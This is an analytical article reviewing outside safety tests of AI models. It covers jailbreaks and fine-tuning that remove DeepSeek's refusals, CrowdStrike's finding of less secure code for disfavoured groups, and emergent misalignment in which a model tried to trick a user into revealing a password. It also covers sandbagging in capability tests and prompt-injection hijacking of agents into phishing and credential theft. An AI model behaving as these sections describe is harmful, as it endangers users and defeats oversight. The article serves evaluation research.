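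Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried about a dozen jailbreaks on R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored the answers for how specific and convincing the harmful help was, so their results are not simple success rates. They found R1 "somewhat less robust" than the others, though the margin varied widely between jailbreaks. R1 differed most from the others on non-violent crimes such as fraud and hacking, a category that overlaps with the one where Arrieta and colleagues found it weakest.

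*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that every model tested, including o3-mini, resisted jailbreaks poorly, but R1 had a lower attack success rate than any other open model. R1 sometimes identified the danger in its reasoning and then gave a fairly safe answer, but some jailbreaks misled its reasoning too.

R1 gave more harmful answers than OpenAI's reasoning models in every test with published figures for both. No test shows that it was clearly worse than other open models, and in Cisco's test it nearly tied with Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's own later assessment, in *DeepSeek-R1*, put the model about level with GPT-4o. This is only somewhat more favourable than Cisco's results, since Cisco's attacks succeeded on GPT-4o 86% of the time.

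### Do refusals matter when anyone can download the model?

Many readers who commented on Cisco's post thought the test was pointless. One wrote that an open model has "no jail to break". Others argued that a company building on R1 can add its own filters, that many developers prefer a model with few restrictions, and that Cisco had run a censorship benchmark. Users who download the weights can also remove the safeguards, so a refusal rate measures only the model's default behaviour.

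Murphy and colleagues provide strong evidence for the technical part of this objection. They trained the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 further to remove its refusals. The model had refused almost all direct requests, but after this training it refused very few, and its harmfulness score rose above 80%.

The same technique worked on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, because their developers let customers train the models further, so the objection applies to some closed models too. But the developers of closed models can add a simple filter on the models' answers, which Murphy and colleagues believe would have stopped their attack. They can also stop offering the service, whereas DeepSeek can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

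One reply to the objection is that most users never retrain a model. They use it through an app, an API or an unmodified download, so they encounter its refusals. Retraining also takes skill and equipment. The university team led by Arrieta couldn't run the full R1 even on a server with 512 gigabytes of memory. Someone who wants help with a fraud is more likely to ask a chatbot than to retrain a model, and a refusal may be enough to stop them.

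It is sensible to advise businesses that build on the model to add filters, but they can only follow that advice if they know how little protection the model has on its own. For R1, outside tests were at first the main source of that information.

Murphy and colleagues accept the objection but draw a different conclusion. They want developers to test a model both before and after adding safeguards, and to assess its risks assuming it will help with any request as well as it can. On this view, refusal tests are worth running but can't show that an open-weight model is safe to release. Its safety depends on what someone could learn from the model after removing its safeguards, which only a dangerous capability evaluation can measure.

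The objection is right about determined users with some technical skill, who are also the people most likely to cause a catastrophe. It is much weaker for everyone else. How much a failed refusal matters also depends on the request. For the HarmBench paper, one author searched Google for answers to 20 randomly chosen behaviours from each of several test sets. The searches found answers for 55% and 50% of the behaviours sampled from two older sets, but for none of those sampled from the HarmBench requests that come with background information. A model that answers requests like those in the older sets often adds little to what a web search provides.

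### DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026

DeepSeek's later models refuse direct requests well but are still not hard to jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), published on 11 May, describes FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The team used DeepSeek's official API to send the model requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused every plain request. They then repeated the test with three attacks, none of which needed machine learning expertise.

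| Test | Preparation time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | None | 0% |
| Existing public jailbreak | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| First new attack | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Second new attack | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The lowest result for any attack in any subject area was 98%. Someone had written the public jailbreak for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media. It worked unchanged on V4-Pro, so any improvements DeepSeek made to the safeguards hadn't fixed a weakness that was already public.

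FAR.AI also checked whether the jailbreaks made V4-Pro less capable, which would have made its harmful answers less useful. The model kept almost all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, which makes the result more worrying than if FAR.AI had shown only that it agreed to help. Cisco didn't report a similar check for R1.

Struppek and colleagues don't give the number of requests, but a rate of 99.6% requires at least 223 if it is a plain percentage, so the sample was probably several times larger than Cisco's. They don't name the judge or compare V4-Pro with any other model. The test is strong evidence that V4-Pro's refusals are easy to bypass, but it can't show whether DeepSeek does worse than its competitors. It also can't show whether V4-Pro is weaker than R1, because Cisco used different requests and a different attack.

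V4-Pro would have received a perfect score if tested only on the plain requests. A developer could truthfully publish that score in a model card, but it would not show how the model behaves under attack.

FAR.AI's use of the official API also matters because DeepSeek had rated R1's safety as "superior" only with its risk control system running. Either DeepSeek had such a system on its API in May 2026 and it stopped almost none of FAR.AI's attacks, or API customers lacked the protection behind that rating.

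*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's long technical report on its V4 models, lists no section on safety in its table of contents. The headings cover the models' design, computing infrastructure, training, benchmark scores and performance on tasks such as Chinese writing, web search and office work. The peer-reviewed R1 paper, by contrast, had a safety statement and supplement.

DeepSeek may not be required to publish a safety report on V4-Pro. The model uses 49 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a tenth of California's threshold and just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The later stages of training could have taken the total above the EU's threshold.

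*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a September report on a newer model, does include hacking tests, including CyberGym, which SpaceXAI also used for Grok 4.5. DeepSeek lists these tests under "agentic capabilities", alongside coding and office automation, so it presents skill at exploiting software flaws as a measure of performance.

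## Looking for faults that standard tests miss: DeepSeek's code for disfavoured groups

Cisco tested R1 with requests that a model should refuse, but a model can also fail on harmless requests. For example, it might write a secure web page for one customer and an insecure one for another, and a tester who used only harmful requests would miss this. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, looked for this kind of fault in R1 by asking it for ordinary programs. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the code had serious flaws more often when the instructions mentioned people or places that are politically sensitive in China.

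### How paired prompts work

In paired-prompt testing, the tester sends a model two versions of a request that differ in one irrelevant detail and compares the answers. Social scientists use the same design when they send employers identical CVs under different names. A careful test has five steps:

1. Choose tasks whose results someone can score, such as programs that may contain security flaws.
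2. Change one detail that shouldn't affect the answer, and keep the model version, settings and all other wording the same.
3. Send each version many times, because a model's answers vary.
4. Score the answers without knowing which version produced them.
5. Compare the rates, and count refusals separately.

The test also needs a neutral detail for comparison, because adding any text can change a model's performance. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, gave two models programming problems along with 18 descriptions of the user, varying nationality, gender and experience. Every description improved the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, by 3.4% to 5.7%. A tester who compared only one nationality with no description might have concluded that the model favoured that country.

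### What CrowdStrike did

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases, web development and cryptography. It varied the system prompt, which told R1 that it was a coding assistant and, in most versions, who the code was for.

Most of the 121 wordings combined a type of customer, such as a financial institution or an industrial control system, with a place or group. The places and groups included the USA, Taiwan, Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority in western China), Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans) and the Islamic State. Another 13 wordings named real organisations, including CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike sent every task five times with each wording, which produced 30,250 responses per model.

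The firm ran the full R1 from its downloaded weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the results. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

With no added detail in the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, reports a similar rate of 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%.

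R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. When R1 refused, its written reasoning often included a detailed plan for the program, sometimes with pieces of code, but its final answer was a one-sentence refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". The firm ran only the model's weights, so the refusals must come from R1's training.

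Users can see a refusal and try another model, but they may not notice insecure code. In one example, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a program to process PayPal payments. R1 wrote a secure version when the prompt named no customer. When the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, the code contained secret values, handled user data insecurely and wasn't valid in the programming language, though R1's response described it as following PayPal's best practices.

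In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur group, using a prompt with several sensitive terms. R1 built a working sign-up form and an administrator's panel but included no check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Every version it produced had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. A request for a football fan club's website produced much milder flaws. The follow-up is weaker evidence than the main study because the two requests differed in more than one detail and CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of repetitions.

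### How strong is the Tibet result?

CrowdStrike describes the rise from 19% to 27.2% as "almost 50%". The relative increase is 43%, which amounts to about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. Most of the code for the Tibetan customer still passed.

The post gives no p-value for this comparison, but one calculated from its published figures is about 0.03. Each wording has 250 responses (50 tasks, five runs each), so 27.2% is 68 responses and 19% is 47 or 48. The calculation treats the responses as independent, which is only roughly true because each task appears five times.

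A p-value of 0.03 would be fair evidence if CrowdStrike had tested only one wording, but it tested 120 besides the baseline. Even if none had any effect, about six would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and about three of those would show worse code. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of about 0.0004. A wording would need a rate of about 33% to meet that threshold. The Tibet wording doesn't meet it, and readers can't tell whether CrowdStrike picked that wording in advance or because it stood out.

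It is better to pool the responses for each place or group. The list of wordings implies that each one appeared in 12 wordings, which gives about 3,000 responses per trigger. At that sample size, a difference of about two percentage points from the prompts that named no place or group would have a p-value of 0.05, and a difference of about three points would still be significant after correcting for eight triggers. CrowdStrike writes that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to "significantly less secure code", which may refer to pooled results. But it doesn't say which statistical test it used or whether it corrected for multiple comparisons, and it doesn't publish a full table of rates.

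Uren suspected that CrowdStrike was "cherry-picking particularly egregious results". He noted that the post gives no rates for Taiwan, for Hong Kong, or for Tibet without the control system, and assumed those rates were less bad. A table of all 121 rates would show whether he was right. CrowdStrike must have these figures and could publish them without revealing dangerous information.

### The figures from September

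CrowdStrike's results had first appeared in the Washington Post in September 2025, with different numbers. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the newspaper's report that 22.8% of R1's answers had flaws when the request was for an industrial control system, rising to 42.1% when the Islamic State would be running the system. R1 refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State and 45% of those for Falun Gong.

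The September and November reports probably describe the same experiment. The Falun Gong refusal rate is the same in both, and 22.8% and 27.2% each correspond to a whole number of responses out of 250. The baselines differ because the November figure of 19% is for prompts with no added detail, while the September figure of 22.8% is for prompts that already mention a control system.

| System prompt | Vulnerable code | Responses (calculated) |
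|---|---|---|
| No added detail | 19% | 47 or 48 of 250 |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | 57 of 250 |
| Industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% | 68 of 250 |
| Industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% | Not out of 250; possibly 40 of 95 |

If the figures do belong together, CrowdStrike's main example changes two details at once. Mentioning a control system accounts for nearly half of the 8-point rise, and adding Tibet accounts for the other 4.4 points. The p-value for adding Tibet is about 0.26, so the published numbers for this example are compatible with the possibility that mentioning Tibet has no effect.

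The Islamic State result is much stronger. No whole number of responses out of 250 gives 42.1%, so CrowdStrike probably left out the refusals. If R1 refused about 61% of these requests, roughly 95 to 100 answers remained, and 40 vulnerable answers out of 95 would give 42.1%. The p-value against the plain control system would then be about 0.0004, close to the threshold for 120 comparisons. Leaving out refusals is reasonable, but it complicates the comparison because the tasks R1 accepted may have been harder to code securely than those it refused.

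The same result reveals little about Chinese politics, since governments around the world condemn the Islamic State. It also may not be a fault. One reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware report *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* asked whether anyone wanted DeepSeek to write perfect code for the group. The report's subheading attributes "nearly twice as many flaws" to code for Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan as well, but The Washington Post had described requests for those three as only "somewhat more apt" to get poor code.

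### Checking the judge

All these rates depend on a judge model. One person at CrowdStrike checked it by scoring 85 randomly chosen responses by the same rules, and the judge was right about vulnerable code in 77 of them (91%). Allowing for sampling error, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 82% to 95%.

Mistakes of this size don't invalidate the result if the judge makes them equally often for every wording. They would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 9% of safe programs and misses 9% of vulnerable ones. Measured rates of 19% and 27.2% would then correspond to true rates of 12% and 22%, a wider gap than CrowdStrike reported.

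The judge model could skew the results if it is stricter with some wordings than with others. Code for a Uyghur group may name the group in its comments or page titles, and the name could affect the judge's rating. If the judge wrongly flagged about ten more of every hundred safe programs when they contained the word "Tibet", that alone would produce the 8-point gap. CrowdStrike's check couldn't have detected this, because it covered only 85 responses across 121 wordings, an average of less than one per wording.

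*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) gives a reason to take the risk seriously. It tested how language models detect vulnerable code when the wording around the code changes. With a neutral prompt, Meta's LLaMA 4 flagged 91% of vulnerable C and C++ programs but also 91% of safe ones, so its verdicts didn't distinguish between them. With one positively framed prompt, it flagged only 57% of the same safe programs. CrowdStrike's judge was clearly much more accurate, but its accuracy under a neutral description doesn't guarantee that it ignores political names.

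The 85 responses may also not represent R1 well. CrowdStrike reports an F1 score of 0.89 for the judge, which combines the share of its warnings that were right with the share of vulnerable programs it caught. If CrowdStrike calculated the score in the usual way, a score of 0.89 with eight errors means that 31 to 42 of the 85 programs (36% to 49%) were vulnerable. That is about twice R1's baseline rate, so the sample may have included many answers from weaker models.

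A tester can reduce these problems by removing the political terms from the code before scoring it and having two people check at least a few dozen answers for each main wording. Programs that scan code for known flaws offer another check. They miss many flaws but aren't influenced by whom the code is for.

### An unsuccessful replication

At least one outside group tried to reproduce the study's result and could not. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by the LessWrong user gersonkroiz, describes attempts made with a colleague in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They tried two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five runs each, and had a judge model score the code from 1 to 5. Then they replaced the scores with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. Finally, they ran the triggers on 282 examples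 from CyberSecEval 4, a test set that Meta and CrowdStrike built, and used a scanning program instead of a judge model. None of the three methods showed a noticeable difference.

The first test was too small to be evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per trigger, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would reach a p-value of 0.05 only about 28% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 410 answers per wording. The CyberSecEval run was larger, but it could still easily have missed a real effect of this size.

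The baselines were also very different. The judge in the first test rated 85% of R1's programs as vulnerable even with no trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. One reader suspected the scoring was wrong, then looked at the programs and concluded that R1 really had written insecure code. gersonkroiz acknowledged having no security background and pointed out that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its experiment. The two baselines can't have come from the same tasks scored to the same standard. Since CrowdStrike published neither its 50 tasks nor its judge's instructions, nobody can find out where the two tests differ.

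The refusal results are harder to explain, because CrowdStrike found that R1 refused 45% of the time for Falun Gong, and even a small test should detect an effect that large. In one set of problems, gersonkroiz's group told R1 that it worked for a company promoting Falun Gong's ideology, and R1 solved them normally. R1 began refusing only when the group linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

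One possible reason is that they used a different copy of R1. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. Answers from one copy of R1 differed markedly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but answers from a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Both copies gave ordinary answers on American politics. The post doesn't say where its copy of R1 ran, so this explanation is a guess. Anyone repeating the study should download the weights, as CrowdStrike did, and measure refusals first.

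### Tests of other models

The closest test of other models is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government. It compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen used nearly the same system prompt as CrowdStrike, with 27 wordings, and improved on CrowdStrike's design by adding harmless customers, such as a restaurant and a photographer, for comparison.

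Its main result comes from asking models to build an administrator's console, with and without naming a US government agency as the customer. Naming the agency raised the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by 20% and 5%. The score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

The Qwen result is large enough to justify a follow-up, but the study gives little support for the smaller changes. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 wordings, that would be seven or eight scored programs per combination. The technical appendix gives no p-values or margins of error. Booz Allen attributes the missing scores to refusals, but the refusal rates it reports for politically sensitive tasks average only 35% across the five models. Some of the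 unscored runs may have been code audits, which produce no new program to score.

The appendix is also inconsistent about refusals. It states that every Chinese model refused the China-related version of each sensitive task "in all cases" and accepted a matching version about Russia, yet it reports average refusal rates from 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80% for MiniMax M2.5. The Russian versions are a good control because they can show whether a model refuses because the task helps the US military or because it concerns China, but the appendix gives no separate rates for them.

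Some of Booz Allen's other tests compare prompts that differ in more than one way. It gave one set of models a long description of an American defence engineer whose code had to meet strict security standards, while the neutral description mentioned no security requirements. If the models wrote safer code for the American engineer, the security requirements could be the reason.

Booz Allen says its findings are consistent with other studies, but its results for American customers seem to be the opposite of CrowdStrike's. According to Tom's Hardware, the most secure code in CrowdStrike's test was for projects in the United States. The two studies tested different models, and DeepSeek may have changed its training between R1 and V4-Pro. Still, neither result supports a general claim that Chinese models write worse code for Americans. Kimi is another exception. It had the lowest overall vulnerability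 score, better than Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026).

Qwen3-Coder has the most evidence against it. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US*, reports that the model wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one, and that an application for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. Booz Allen found an effect in the same direction, but the sizes aren't comparable because Booz Allen reports a percentage change in a vulnerability score, while Arghire reports a change in the chance that an application can be hacked.

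For Western models, the best comparison is the study by Gupta and colleagues, which covers more than 35,000 programs. GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often mentioned the user's background in their answers or reasoning, and including it in the prompt slightly changed how many problems they solved. Neither model wrote consistently less secure code for any type of user. However, the study used short puzzles from programming contests, which offer few chances to make the password and login mistakes that CrowdStrike found, and it didn't test political or religious groups.

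### Why would a model do this?

Some people saw sabotage in the CrowdStrike results. VentureBeat wrote of DeepSeek, "It built it. It shipped it." US congressman Darin LaHood said the research showed the Chinese Communist Party would "use any tool at its disposal" against American security. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, linked the findings to the threat of Chinese cyber espionage.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, although in September Adam Meyers, one of its senior vice-presidents, had listed deliberate sabotage as a possible explanation. Booz Allen found no backdoors and no proof of intent in the models it tested. Sabotage would also be an odd explanation for the pattern, because the code for Tibet was usually sound, the worst code went to the Islamic State, and American customers, the most obvious targets for espionage, got the best.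 These results can be explained without intent, though testing a model's output can't rule it out.

Another explanation in the Washington Post report was uneven training data. Code from Tibet might be scarcer or of lower quality than code from the United States, and the model might imitate the code it was trained on. This could explain a difference between places, but it is less convincing for Falun Gong or the Islamic State, since a model is unlikely to have been trained on enough code from either to learn a style.

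CrowdStrike prefers an explanation based on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The training had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when a certain phrase was present, and the model later misbehaved only when the prompt contained that phrase.

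CrowdStrike suggests that a similar effect occurred in R1 in the opposite direction, from political training to insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained R1 to follow them, the model may have learned to associate Falun Gong or the Uyghurs with something bad, which may then have affected its code. The experiment with the trigger phrase makes it plausible that a few words could switch on bad behaviour. But that experiment started with insecure code and ended with hostile opinions, and nobody has shown the reverse. Booz Allen's results for Kimi count somewhat against CrowdStrike's idea, because Kimi refused many politically sensitive tasks without writing worse code for the US agency.

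A Slashdot commenter suggested a simpler explanation. R1 was trained on a great deal of text describing these groups as bad, so it may treat the request as one for something bad and comply. This would require no special political training, and it fits the finding that the effect was largest for the Islamic State, which writers in every language condemn.

The most mundane explanation is that models are sensitive to almost any change in a prompt. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that removing a single grammatical part of a request could significantly change how often open models wrote insecure code. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found more vulnerabilities as requests became less clear, complete and consistent. Another Slashdot reader suggested that mentioning Falun Gong might distract R1, which would waste part of its reasoning on what the group had to do with a to-do list,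 and that mentioning the Monty Python film crew might have the same effect.

A tester could check that suggestion by adding a dozen unusual but uncontroversial groups to CrowdStrike's list and comparing their pooled rate with that of the politically sensitive ones. If both rose equally, distraction would be the likely cause. CrowdStrike's named companies and its mention of the USA partly provide this comparison, but they are familiar customers for software and so less likely to distract a model.

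Open weights also allow a more direct test. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity inside R1 associated with the Chinese government's positions, and describes how to strengthen or weaken it and measure the effect on political answers. If weakening the pattern also made the code for Tibet or Falun Gong safer, that would be good evidence for CrowdStrike's explanation. If it made no difference, a more general association or distraction would be more likely.

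For now, a learned association seems the most plausible cause of the Islamic State result, and distraction could explain much of the rest. CrowdStrike reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 often showed "even more extreme biases", which suggests that the effect isn't limited to one set of weights. Either cause could explain the smaller model's biases, because training on R1's answers could have passed on an association, and a smaller model may also be easier to distract.

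### Comparing GPT-4.1 with its predecessor

A tester can also keep the prompt the same and change the model. This is useful when a developer replaces a model without publishing a safety report, because the older model provides a baseline. Two outside groups did this with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a system card in April 2025, and TechCrunch reported their results that month.

Evans's group repeated its insecure-code experiment on GPT-4.1. Evans said that after this training, the model gave misaligned answers at a "substantially higher" rate than GPT-4o had. It also did things the group hadn't seen before, such as trying to trick a user into revealing a password. Neither model behaved this way after training on secure code, so the additional training alone wasn't the cause.

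The group had altered GPT-4.1 before testing it, so the finding doesn't mean that the model was hostile to its ordinary users. It matters mainly to businesses that train the model further on their own data, which may contain bad code that nobody has noticed. A standard refusal test of the released model would not have found the problem.

SplxAI, the firm that later tested Grok 4 with different system prompts, ran about 1,000 simulated cases on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 strayed from its assigned subject and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. SplxAI said this was because GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions closely but handles vague ones badly. A business can easily describe a chatbot's task, but it can't list every behaviour it wants to rule out.

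If this is right, some of the difference comes from using a prompt written for the older model, and a more detailed prompt would reduce it. OpenAI had published advice on writing prompts for GPT-4.1. But a business that switched models and kept its old system prompt would have had the weaker protection that SplxAI measured. OpenAI had issued no safety report to warn it.

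## Measuring dangerous capabilities and agent hijacking

Cisco tested R1's refusals for less than $50. Evaluating dangerous capabilities takes much more work. The tester has to find out whether a model can finish difficult tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and a model may fail because of a flaw in the test rather than a lack of ability. Most of the evaluations described here come from METR and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce.

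### What a capability test needs

METR tested R1 in early 2025 without DeepSeek's involvement, using a copy hosted by another company. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes 76 tasks in hacking, AI research, software engineering and the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. The tasks take a person between five minutes and eight hours. METR timed experts to get these figures, but estimated the times for 18 tasks that needed skills its experts lacked. For the AI research tasks, it collected 71 eight-hour attempts by human specialists.

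A language model only produces text, so METR also needed a scaffold, the software that turns the text into actions. At each step, R1 wrote a plan, proposed six commands and rated each one twice. The scaffold then ran the command with the highest average rating. Each run could last up to ten hours and use up to 8 million tokens, and METR ran nearly every task at least five times.

METR then fitted a curve relating the length of a task to R1's chance of completing it. R1 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take experts 35 minutes. For V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, the figure was slightly under 33 minutes. No model in the comparison had an 80% chance of completing tasks longer than 20 minutes.

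On six AI research tasks, R1 performed about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile when both had 16 hours per task. R1's time was split into many half-hour runs and only the best result counted, so the score doesn't show that it could work productively all day.

METR made the tasks easier than real cybercrime or self-copying, so a model that passes them isn't necessarily dangerous. A model probably lacks the dangerous ability if it fails them, provided the test drew out everything it could do.

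### Why a low score is a lower bound

That condition is hard to meet. Testers adjust prompts and scaffolds until a model performs at its best, a process they call elicitation. METR spent less than a week on this for R1, and the model's scores on a separate practice set rose noticeably. R1 sometimes invented the results of commands it had never run, or issued several commands at once. METR thought that basic extra training for agent work could greatly improve its performance. The 35-minute result therefore applies to R1 with METR's tools in March 2025, and someone with better tools could have got better results.

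The wording of a prompt can affect test results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the open-weight model, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR didn't check R1 for this and warns that its tests would not reliably catch it.

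Some errors push scores up instead. If a benchmark is public, its answers may be in the model's training data. METR also discarded runs that ended in server errors, and acknowledges that careless behaviour by the agent may have caused some of them. So a score is a lower bound only if the tasks are new to the model and the tester counts every failure.

### What open weights make easier

METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 11 reports published up to November 2025. METR wrote eight in partnership with a developer and three, on DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models, without company involvement. The list has no report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, the three best-known closed models whose safety documentation was late or missing.

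With open weights, a tester doesn't need the developer's permission, can keep the same version for as long as the work takes, and can switch off every filter. CAISI needed special access to measure the capabilities of closed models. It tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on versions with their outer safeguards disabled, which the public can't use. When an ordinary customer tests a closed model, a low score may be due to its filters rather than a lack of capability.

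The tester has to supply the computers and can set the model up wrongly. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips and reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check that its copy worked properly.

CAISI left the open-weight models' trained refusals in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them. It therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

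### How a hijacking test is scored

Hijacking is possible because an agent receives its user's instructions and outside material, such as emails and web pages, as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains how testers measure this weakness with AgentDojo, the public test set that xAI used for Grok 4. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task from its user and encounters planted instructions to do something malicious. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent is hijacked, meaning that it completes the malicious task.

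The success rate of hijacking attacks depends heavily on who wrote them. CAISI tried AgentDojo's standard attacks on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and AISI then developed attacks for this model, using some of the user tasks for practice and keeping others for the final test. Their best attack succeeded 81% of the time. Grok 4 could have a similar weakness despite xAI's figure of 2% on the same test set.

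Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate on five malicious tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance on each attempt, 25 attempts would almost always have been enough, so the 80% figure means that some attacks worked easily while others hardly ever did. An attack that works 11% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts, so the attacks that still failed probably had success rates well below 11%.

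An average also mixes minor harms with serious ones. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. A low success rate on the ransom task could matter more than a high success rate on the email task.

Success rates from a public competition look much lower. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, of which 8,648 worked. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. These figures include every participant's failed attempts, whereas CAISI's 81% is the rate for the best attack that specialists could find. The competition also defined success more strictly, requiring the agent to carry out the harmful action and meet set criteria for concealing it. An agent that obeyed the attacker but told its user could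 count as hijacked in AgentDojo and as safe in the competition.

Participants hijacked every model at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. A tester with little time should therefore start with attacks that have hijacked a resistant model.

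### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

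Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading US models to follow planted instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. When CAISI added a common jailbreak to openly malicious requests, R1-0528 answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US models.

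CAISI's announcement doesn't give the number of hijacking scenarios or malicious requests these numbers are based on. This matters most for the hijacking result, because a ratio of 12 is compatible with attackers succeeding 6% of the time or 96% of the time. A business could perhaps accept an agent that attackers hijack 6% of the time, but at 96% it shouldn't let the agent read email at all.

The jailbreak gap in CAISI's test is much wider than the 14 points between R1 and GPT-4o in Cisco's. CAISI tested newer US models and used a known technique, which developers can train their models to resist, while Cisco's program searched for an attack that worked. CAISI's result is good evidence that DeepSeek had done less than OpenAI and Anthropic to guard against familiar jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that the US models would refuse 92% of requests from a determined attacker.

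The best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, most clearly in software engineering and hacking. Scores also differed between versions of DeepSeek's models. In results that CAISI published that December for comparison with a newer model, R1 solved 16.7% of the challenges in Cybench, the hacking benchmark that xAI also used. R1-0528 solved 35.5%, V3.1 solved 40% and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Anyone who relied on a January test of R1 to judge R1-0528 would have underestimated its hacking ability by about half.

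### Hijacking and safeguards in GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 describes the agency's hijacking test in more detail. The test is private and has four malicious tasks, which the attacker plants in an email, a calendar event or a document. CAISI tries 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and picks the best one for each combination of model, task and hiding place. It then reports how well that attack works on a fresh set of scenarios. CAISI counts a hijack even if the agent only partly completes the malicious task.

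The fresh set keeps luck from inflating the reported success rate. Suppose all 31 attacks were equally weak and each worked 10% of the time. If a tester tried them on 20 scenarios and reported the best score, that score would be 25% or more about three times in four, which is more than double the true rate.

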